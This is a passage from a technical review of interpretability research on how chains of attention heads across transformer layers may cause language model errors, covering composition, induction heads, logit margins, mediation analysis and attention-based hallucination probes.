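# Cross-layer attention head circuits in language model errors: correlational and causal evidence

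## How attention heads in different layers pass information to each other

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are made of stacked layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier places in the text to the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, have found groups of heads that do a recognisable job together, and they call these groups circuits. In a cross-layer head circuit, or pipeline, the heads are in different layers, and the earlier head affects the answer by changing what the later one does.

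The best-known circuits explain things that models get right, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Circuits might also explain why a model sometimes gives a wrong answer when it can give the right one. Perhaps an early head passes on misleading information, a later head copies or amplifies it, and the wrong answer gets the highest score. Testing this requires knowing fairly exactly how heads can influence one another.

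### The residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on it keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. In lightly simplified notation from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

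$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h^{l}\left(x_{\le i}^{l-1}\right) + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

The new state is the old state plus the sum of the head outputs and the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). The MLP works on one position at a time, and its input $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ already includes the outputs of the heads in the same layer. Only the heads move information between positions. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector.

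After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector is a sum, so if one treats the last normalisation as a fixed rescaling, each logit is also a sum that includes a separate term for each head and each MLP.

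*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes for later layers to read, unless something deletes it. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can use separate parts of it and never interact. If a head in layer 5 and a head in layer 9 both matter for an answer, the first doesn't necessarily feed the second. Heads in the same layer can't feed each other within one pass through the network, because they run in parallel on the same input.

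### What one head does

A head makes two computations that are separable in principle. One settles where it attends, the other what it writes.

For the first, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by another matrix $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

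$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For the second, the head multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, and sends the average through an output projection $W_O$ into the residual stream:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

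This split is enough to produce errors without any chain of heads. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs. For example, a head might help the model predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep". Its output then depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", which also makes the model more likely to produce "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors "bugs" but did not measure how much they harm the model's performance.

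### Three routes from an earlier head to a later one

A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which already contains the output of earlier heads. An earlier head can therefore affect the later head's queries, keys or values, and *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual names for these three routes.

In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the current position and changes the later head's query, which changes which earlier positions match. In K-composition, the earlier head writes at a previous position and changes the key there, so the later head attends to that position more or less. In V-composition, the earlier head also writes at the attended position, but it changes the content that the later head copies, not the attention pattern. Two heads linked by V-composition act much like a single extra "virtual" head whose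 attention pattern is the product of the two originals. Q- and K-composition can't be described as simply, because one head changes where the other attends.

Experiments can test the query, key and value routes separately. Recording a model's attention patterns and forcing it to reuse them stops changes in queries and keys from having any effect, so only the value route stays open. Elhage and colleagues used this method on a two-layer model and found that V-composition contributed little there. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) cuts all three routes, one at a time, in a toy model with two layers and one head in each. The model's task is to name the recipient in a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one of them. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries removed about 100%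 of the model's accuracy, compared with about 93% for the values and about 27% for the keys. With one head per layer, the source of the missing signal is obvious. A large model has dozens of heads per layer, and the same subtraction would remove all their contributions at once.

It is also possible to look for composition in the weights, without running the model on any text. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues compute

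$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines a head's query and key matrices, $W_{OV}$ combines its value and output matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high value means that head $h_2$ is sensitive to the directions in which $h_1$ writes. That makes a connection possible, but it can't show that the connection does anything on a particular prompt. The measurement has a slightly awkward history, too. A software bug affected the original figure, and the corrected version shows more composition than the first one did, although the main K-composition link survived.

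### The induction head

That link is part of the standard example of two heads that work only in sequence. In the token sequence A B C A, the pattern so far suggests B as the next token, and a model can predict it in two steps.

At each position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the preceding token and copies information about it to that position. An induction head in a later layer then forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copied information.

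| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Match with the query from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | low |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | high |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | low |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | low |

The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the logit of B. Removing either head breaks this circuit. Without the first head, the induction head has nothing to match against. The first head writes its information at position 2, but the model's prediction is read from position 4, so that information can reach the prediction only through a later head, which in this circuit is the induction head.

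Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by behaviour on random repeated sequences: the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output raises that token's logit. A common shortcut scores only the attention. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives models a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens twice over and averages the attention that each token in the second copy, except the last, pays to the position just after its earlier occurrence. The token at position $N+1$ repeats the one at position 1, for instance, so what counts is its attention to position 2:

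$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

A high score identifies a candidate for the later head, but it doesn't show which earlier head supplies the keys or whether the copying half of the circuit works.

Several lines of evidence support this sequence. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the previous token's key, which is what the first head would otherwise provide. One-layer models then developed the ability they had lacked, predicting tokens late in a text much better than early ones. This is good evidence about what the second head needs, but it doesn't show how heads are connected in any particular trained model, and those connections vary. Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also builds induction heads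 through Q-composition, in which the earlier head finds the previous A and fetches its position, and the later head attends to the token after it.

Removing the early heads from trained models is a more direct test, but the results are rather weak. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy on artificial induction sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. When randomly chosen heads were removed instead, accuracy was 4.40%. In another model, OLMoE, removing previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.30%, so most of the drop may have little to do with previous-token heads.

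A two-head circuit is the minimal case. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminates between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that models get from repetition, depending on the model, so many heads evidently contribute to that benefit.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". One set of heads carries the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Another set attends from the second "Aunt" back to that "Sally" and copies it. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the "Sally" position, but only where it entered the keys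 of the copying heads. The model then stopped saying "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of the rest was frozen. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate. The experiment shows that the copying heads depend on the information in their keys, but it doesn't isolate the earlier component that put it there.

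Attention patterns alone may not show such a dependence at all. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". A head in an earlier layer had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related features at the "a" position, which the later head's keys picked up. *HeadVis* also describes an early head with three unrelated functions, one of which is linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776. A label like "induction head" may therefore describe what a head does on only some inputs.

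### Errors and the logit margin

Induction can cause errors when a repeated pattern changes. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" until "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues tracked how a model's prediction at "Potter" changed over training. During the short window when induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" because it now expected "Dursley". The timing suggests that the circuit behind correct copying also produced this mistake, but the researchers did not remove any heads to check this for that token.

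Calling "Dursley" an error requires a labelling rule, which states how to decide which answer is right. Here the right answer is whatever comes next in the text; for a quiz question, it might be a reference answer. Any wrong answer under the rule is an error, even if the model answers correctly once a misleading part of the prompt is removed. For example, a model might answer "Lyon" when a user asks for the capital of France and adds "I think it's Lyon", but answer "Paris" without the remark. The misleading part could also be a set of worked examples with false labels, which some heads copy. Such pairs of prompts show that the model can produce the right answer, and they provide two runs to compare. If a model gets the question wrong in every wording, it may just lack the fact, so there is less reason to look for a pipeline.

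To measure how close the model came to answering otherwise, researchers compare two logits. The logit margin is

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{wrong}) - \text{logit}(\text{right})$$

If the wrong answer, "Lyon", has a logit of 12.0 and the right answer, "Paris", has a logit of 11.2, the margin is 0.8, and the model rates "Lyon" about 2.2 times as probable as "Paris". A negative margin means the right answer scores higher. Many papers subtract in the opposite order, so signs need checking. Because logits are sums, one can also calculate each head's direct contribution to the margin. A previous-token head may contribute almost nothing directly and still be indispensable, because it affects the margin through a later head.

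The margin ignores anything that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally, which is usually helpful. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that the margin can move because either answer's score changed. Crude damage that pushes the model towards uniform guessing also shrinks a wrong answer's lead, which can look like a partial repair on a set of errors. Rescaled margins need extra care. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer model, divides the change in the margin by the gap between two reference runs. It uses the gap's absolute value because, on prompts that the model gets wrong, the usual formula would give a higher score to changes that make the model more wrong.

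### Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The margin describes the end of the computation. To see when a wrong answer takes the lead, researchers often apply the final readout to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U$$

This method, the logit lens, assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others, by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and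 a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues proposed a "tuned lens", which first passes each layer's vector through a learned linear map plus a constant. It is much less biased, but it is trained to match the model's final output, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that it tends to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate concepts. This is a drawback for studying errors, since the lens might show the model's wrong answer at a layer that so far holds only the concepts leading to it. A newer method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead uses the effect that a small change at a given layer has on later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. Its readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

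Lenses give useful hints about the layer at which an error emerges. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites work by Halawi and colleagues in which false worked examples derailed the model's predictions only after a critical layer. But a lens reads the whole residual stream at once, so it can't separate one head's contribution from another's. *PatchLens* (2026) notes the more basic limitation that a lens shows what information is present in a layer, which may differ from what the model goes on to use.

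## What it means to say that a chain of heads causes an error

In the earlier example, a model names Lyon as the capital of France after the user suggests it. A researcher might find an early head that attends to the user's remark and a late head that raises the logit of "Lyon", and conclude that the two form a pipeline that causes the error. That conclusion contains four claims, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

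### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is *association*, meaning that the two heads behave differently when the model gets the answer wrong. For example, both might be more active on prompts that lead to "Lyon" than on prompts that lead to "Paris". Recordings of ordinary runs can support this claim, but they would look the same if the two heads responded to the remark independently, or if neither influenced the answer.

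*Individual effect* is the claim that changing either head changes the error. If removing the early head shrinks the lead of "Lyon", that head matters for this answer, and the same is true of the late head. But two heads can each increase that lead by separate routes, so both removals can shrink it even if the heads don't form a chain.

*Mediation* means that the early head acts through the late one, which makes the pair a chain. Supporting this claim requires comparing the early head's effect when the late head's output can change in response with its effect when that output is held fixed.

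The strongest claim is *specificity*, which means that the chain contributes to the error in particular and doesn't merely serve the task. If the two heads copy whatever answer the user suggests, they also help when the user correctly writes "I think it's Paris". Removing them would prevent some errors and lose some correct answers. Such a chain can still cause "Lyon" on this prompt, so a failure of specificity doesn't refute mediation. But "error circuit" is then a misleading name for a copying circuit that received a wrong suggestion, and removing it is probably a poor repair.

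There is some reason to expect specificity to fail often. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct puzzles that require tracking a long series of actions, and looked for the heads that write the answer most directly. Of the ten strongest heads for wrong predictions, six were also among the ten strongest for correct ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) raises the related question of whether heads missing from a known circuit might cause errors through a separate mechanism or by modifying what the circuit computes.

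Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers, and roughly half were open to a stronger reading than the experiments supported. Typically, researchers patch some components, see the output change and write of "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other circuits might also produce it. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

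Joshi and colleagues place claims on a three-step ladder from the study of causality: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Individual effect and mediation are both claims about interventions. "Without this chain, the model would have answered 'Paris' to this prompt" is a counterfactual, and they regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems a little too pessimistic for one head and one prompt, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the head changed and look at the answer. But the answer may depend on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output and what else is held fixed, and it shows nothing about other prompts.

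### Huang's five rungs

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a finer scale with five levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role.

Decodability means that a simple classifier (a probe) can recover a piece of information from the model's internal vectors. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials in which the model had picked the wrong candidate, and the probe still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. This report therefore treats both correlation and decodability as forms of association.

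Huang's intervention effect corresponds to individual effect but adds a useful requirement that the chosen heads matter more than randomly chosen ones on examples not used to choose them. Huang places five GPT-2 heads at this level and no higher, because the evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic weakened in a larger run.

Huang uses "specific contribution" to refer to that comparison between copying and arithmetic. Specificity to an error is narrower because it compares right and wrong answers within one task. Induction heads might matter a lot for copying and not at all for arithmetic, yet contribute to correct and incorrect copies alike. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) also compare tasks in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They removed about 3% of heads, chosen for their role in logical deduction, and accuracy on deduction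 problems collapsed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, but by less, so these heads aren't exclusive to deduction. The experiment doesn't show whether they contribute more to wrong deductions than to right ones.

Huang's ladder has no separate rung for mediation. It would be part of the top rung, mechanistic role, for which Huang would want further evidence such as activation patching or tests of how a head's behaviour depends on its input. A single ladder fits badly here because an experiment can show that one head acts through another without showing that either is specific to anything.

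### Total effects and effects through a later head

Mediation needs a more exact definition. Call the early head $A$, the sender, and the late head $B$, the receiver. Let $m(a, b)$ be the logit margin (wrong minus right), where $a$ is 1 if $A$ is intact and 0 if it is removed, and $b$ is the output of $B$. Write $B_1$ for the output that $B$ produces when $A$ is intact and $B_0$ for its output when $A$ is gone. Then

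$$\text{total effect} = m(1, B_1) - m(0, B_0)$$

$$\text{effect with the receiver held fixed} = m(1, B_1) - m(0, B_1)$$

$$\text{effect through the receiver} = m(0, B_1) - m(0, B_0)$$

The total effect of $A$ is how far the margin falls when the researcher removes $A$ and lets everything later respond. The effect with the receiver held fixed is how far the margin falls when the researcher removes $A$ but forces $B$ to keep its original output. The effect through the receiver is the total effect minus this one. Suppose the margin of "Lyon" over "Paris" is 0.8. Removing $A$ lowers it to −0.3, so the total effect is 1.1. With $B$ held fixed, the margin falls only to 0.6, an effect of 0.2. The effect through $B$ is therefore 0.9.

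These definitions come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains them with a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, one would give patients the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the dose they would have taken without it. Holding a variable fixed can't isolate the indirect effect, because it never blocks the direct path. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if treated. This is rarely possible with human patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. It is possible with language models, because a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary.

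*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), however, defines a direct effect by holding *all* other components fixed. By that definition, a head that writes only at earlier tokens has no direct effect on the next-token prediction. Holding only $B$ fixed is a much weaker restriction, because any remaining effect may have travelled through some other head or an MLP. An effect through $B$ may also have passed through several components on its way from $A$ to $B$. Nguyen and colleagues likewise say that their scores for pairs of heads do not establish direct communication between the two.

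### Five structures with the same correlations

A toy example shows why these distinctions matter. Let $c$ indicate whether a misleading cue, such as the user's remark about Lyon, is present ($c = 1$) or absent ($c = 0$). Heads $A$ and $B$ are both on when the cue is present and both off when it is absent. The model gives the wrong answer when the margin $m$ is above 0.

The two heads can be wired in five ways. In the *chain*, $A$ reads the cue, $B$ copies $A$, and only $B$ affects the margin. In the *shared driver* structure, $B$ reads the cue directly, and $A$ affects neither $B$ nor the margin. In the other three, $B$ also reads the cue directly, but both heads affect the margin: their contributions add up (*sum*), the error requires both (*both needed*), or either one is sufficient (*either enough*). The table shows how far $m$ falls after each intervention when the cue is present.

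| Structure | Margin $m$ | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B fixed | Effect of A through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | $-0.5 + B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared driver | $-0.5 + B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | $-1.5 + A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | $-0.5 + AB$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either enough | $-0.5 + \max(A, B)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the cue present, the margin is 0.5 in every row and the model is wrong. Without the cue, the margin is negative in every row and the model is right. So $A$, $B$ and the error always occur together or not at all, which makes them perfectly correlated in all five structures. Recording more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the structures.

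When heads are removed, the shared driver, sum and either-enough structures each produce a distinctive pattern in the first three columns of results. These columns don't distinguish the chain from the both-needed structure, because in both the margin falls by 1 whether the researcher removes $A$, $B$ or both. In the chain, removing $A$ switches off $B$, while in the both-needed structure $B$ stays on but has no effect without $A$. To distinguish the two by ablation, the researcher has to remove $A$ while holding $B$ fixed. The margin then stays at 0.5 in the chain and falls to −0.5 in the both-needed structure.

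The evidence for a chain is both that removing $A$ has an effect and that this effect disappears when $B$ keeps its original output. A zero in that column is not enough by itself, because the shared driver and either-enough structures also give zero there.

A total effect of zero doesn't show that a head is idle in the intact model. In the either-enough row, removing either head alone changes nothing, though together they account for the whole error. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes backup heads as heads that normally don't do the job but take over when something disrupts the head that does.

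The test can also be run in reverse, by starting from a prompt without the cue and switching heads on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for several senders that feed one receiver. It shows that methods based on removal recover complete "AND" and additive connections but miss parts of "OR" connections, while methods based on restoring activations recover complete "OR" and additive connections but miss parts of "AND" ones. By the same logic, switching on one head does nothing in the both-needed structure, whereas switching on either head in the chain raises the margin by 1, so the reverse test separates these two structures without holding anything fixed. But it gives identical results for the chain and the either-enough structure, so a researcher who avoids holding $B$ fixed has to test switching heads off as well as on.

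Real heads will rarely fit one row exactly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* contrasts a chain with amplification, in which $A$ affects the output directly and $B$ reads $A$ and boosts or cancels the signal. In either case, patching one component at a time shows that both heads matter. If $m = -0.5 + 0.5A + 0.5B$ and $B$ copies $A$, then removing $A$ lowers the margin by 1, or by 0.5 if $B$ is held fixed, so half of the effect runs through $B$. Whether such heads form a chain has no yes-or-no answer, so the useful result is the proportion of the effect that runs through $B$.

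The subtraction can also miss a real chain. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The equivalent for heads is $m = -0.5 + AB$, with $B$ copying $A$. Removing $A$ lowers the margin by 1, and so does removing $A$ with $B$ held fixed, so the subtraction gives an effect through $B$ of zero, even though $A$ controls $B$ and $B$ affects the margin. The third formula above shows why, since it measures the effect of the change in $B$ after $A$ has been removed, when $B$ can no longer affect the margin.

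Nguyen and colleagues instead score pairs of heads by keeping $A$ intact and giving $B$ the output it would have had without $A$. This lowers the margin by 1 in the aspirin-like case, but doesn't lower it in the table's both-needed structure, because $B$ doesn't depend on $A$ there.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) distinguishes two natural direct effects, which hold the mediator at different values. Each adds to a different indirect effect to give the total effect, so a paper that reports an effect "through" a head has to state which version it measured. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studies gender bias, found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads in GPT-2 small roughly added up to the total, although they need not do so in a non-linear model.

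### Useful chains that fail, and heads that compete

In all five structures the heads push towards the wrong answer. An error can also arise because a chain that normally produces the right answer is too weak. Suppose that $B$ copies $A$ and supports the right answer, so that $m = 0.5 - B$, and that the misleading cue switches $A$ off. Both heads are then already off when the model makes the error, so removing them changes nothing. Switching $A$ back on lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and corrects the answer. A researcher who only removed heads from the model's wrong runs would find no chain, which is correct in the sense that no chain is producing the error.

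Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a real case in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found heads whose outputs, read with the logit lens, name the task. On "The capital city of Japan is", one such head gives "cities". Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, give the answer. The task heads were less active on prompts that the model got wrong. When the researchers took the task heads' average output on successful prompts, scaled it up and inserted it into runs on failed prompts, the model got some of them right. More retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to its logit.

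The experiment is good evidence that the task heads influence the retrieval heads. It is weaker evidence that the repair depends on the retrieval heads, since the insertion could have helped by other routes while also changing their output. One could test this by inserting the stronger signal while holding the retrieval heads at their old output. Across 17 tasks, the task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance.

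In competition, by contrast, some components support the right answer, others support the wrong one, and the larger total determines the output, even if no head changes what another does. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure by Interference* that this explains why models miscount closing brackets in code. In CodeLlama-7b, they found one head that favoured the correct number of brackets almost 100% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the full model, because less reliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Increasing the contribution of the reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%.

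This is closest to the sum in the toy example. Suppose one head adds 1.5 to the margin and another subtracts 1, so the wrong answer leads by 0.5. Removing the first head or doubling the second would correct the error, but neither repair would be evidence of a chain. However, Rai and colleagues looked only at components that contribute directly to the final logits, so an unreliable head at the end of the network might still get its bad signal from an earlier one.

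The categories can also overlap. Yang and colleagues gave the model the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the Hwasong-6 is a missile paired with a country, so the pattern could be either maker or country. The model answered "America". On prompts with this ambiguity, the heads for the intended task were less active and the heads for the competing task were more active. A useful chain may have failed, a harmful one may have operated, or both, but the evidence for this case is so far only correlational.

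Li and colleagues propose that chains and competition are combined in their long puzzles. Some earlier heads build up the correct answer, others build up an incorrect one, and both groups feed the later heads that write the answer. Removing single heads from the incorrect group often restored the right answer, which supports an individual effect. Showing mediation would also require the benefit of removing such a head to disappear when the later heads are held at their original output.

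## Correlational evidence: attention patterns and heads that are active together

In the toy example of two heads and a misleading cue, a real chain and four other structures produced exactly the same correlations. Recordings of real models are messier but have the same limitation. The search for heads behind an error often starts with these recordings because they take the least compute to collect. One ordinary run gives the attention pattern and output of every head.

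### What researchers record

The simplest measure is the attention weight that a head gives to a chosen token, such as "Lyon" in the user's remark. Researchers can also add up the weights on a group of tokens. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. They divide the input into the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's output so far, then add up each head's weights within each part. This gives four numbers per head that sum to 1.

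An attention weight shows how much a head attends to a position, which is not necessarily how much it attends to the word there. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that vectors in deeper layers mix information from many tokens, so it is unclear whether they still correspond to single words. The head that attended from "Ivory" to an "a" carrying information about Zambia is an example.

Entropy and divergence ignore where a head attends and measure only how concentrated its attention is. If a head can attend to $T$ tokens with weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$, then

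$$H(a) = -\sum_{j} a_j \log a_j \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(a \,\|\, U) = \log T - H(a)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $U$ gives every token the same weight, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. With four tokens and equal weights, the entropy is 1.39 and the divergence is 0. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the divergence rises to 0.45. The largest possible divergence is $\log T$, which grows with the length of the text, so comparing long and short texts requires some care.

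A probe on head outputs uses what a head writes, or a summary of it, to predict whether the answer is right. It is usually a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ holds the measurements, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Entropies can serve as inputs too. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, feeds such a classifier the mean and maximum attention entropy over an answer, along with a measure of how much attention varies between layers.

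The usual measure for these classifiers is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. More detailed inputs don't always raise AUROC. Wang and colleagues compared their attention sums with the complete output vectors of all heads, which contain more than 40 times as many numbers but did slightly worse in most tests.

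Researchers measure co-activation between heads by recording one number per head on each prompt, such as the head's largest attention weight, and looking for heads whose numbers rise and fall together across prompts.

### Attention divergence in hallucinated answers

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) tested whether attention divergence predicts hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. The study used three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the generated tokens in an answer, then used these averages as inputs to a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets the weights of many heads to zero.

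The probe worked fairly well. Its AUROC was around 0.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, around 0.84 on TriviaQA, and around 0.79 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model.

Answer length may account for a little of the attention probe's performance. In a check on TriviaQA, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.36. Correct answers tended to be shorter, so this is as informative as an AUROC of 0.64 in the other direction, though Van Dijk treats results like this as close to chance or as weak reverse correlations. The attention probe still scored well above 0.64.

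The study found no sign of a single "hallucination head". Dropping the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the probe's inputs raised its AUROC on TriviaQA slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The model itself kept all its heads, so this was not a causal ablation. Across the three model families, the probes had no selected head in common.

That last result has limited importance because Van Dijk counted a head as shared only if its layer number and head number matched exactly, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models could contain heads with the same function that never match. A more informative result is that, within each model, no single head was selected by the probe on all four datasets. Even this may exaggerate the differences between datasets, because a lasso penalty tends to keep a few of several correlated heads and discard the rest.

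The meaning of the divergence is also unclear. Van Dijk makes no causal claim, but suggests that diffuse attention may reflect missing knowledge and that very concentrated attention may mean the model is attending mostly to a misleading token. The most extreme concentrations were more common in wrong answers. But a difference in either direction would have fitted one of these two ideas, so the result doesn't strongly support any account of how the errors arise.

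### An association that changes direction

If weak attention to the image caused hallucinations in vision-language models, the association between the two should have the same direction on different tasks. Wang and colleagues checked this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 9,000 yes/no questions about the objects in 500 images (POPE) and captions that the models wrote for 500 images (COCO). A noun in a caption counted as a hallucination if it named an object missing from the image's annotations.

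The association between attention to the image and hallucination reversed between the two datasets. It was also strongest in different layers in the two models, and different heads within a single model and dataset often had opposite associations. So the explanation that a model hallucinates because it stops attending to the image might fit the evidence from one dataset and contradict the evidence from the other.

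Wang and colleagues did find a more stable pattern when they compared each head with its own baseline. For every head, they calculated the average attention to each of the four sources on tokens that were faithful to the image, then measured deviations from that average in standard deviations. A linear probe on these deviations reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99. The heads that deviated most in one half of the data also tended to do so in the other half. The top tenth from one half accounted for 21–33% of the total deviation in the other, compared with 10–12% by chance.

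The pattern of deviation across heads predicted hallucination better than the total deviation did. When hallucinated and faithful tokens had the same total deviation, the pattern still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.88 or more. Averaging over the heads in each layer therefore loses information, and it reduced the AUROC from about 0.93 to 0.83 on a larger set of captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Wang and colleagues say that the deviations could be a cause of hallucination, a response to it or a partial attempt at self-correction. They also flipped the model's yes/no answer whenever the probe flagged it, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 score on POPE from 86.4 to 89.3. Flipping answers can correct them, but it doesn't change anything inside the model, so it can't show what the heads do.

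### Why a correlated head may not cause the error

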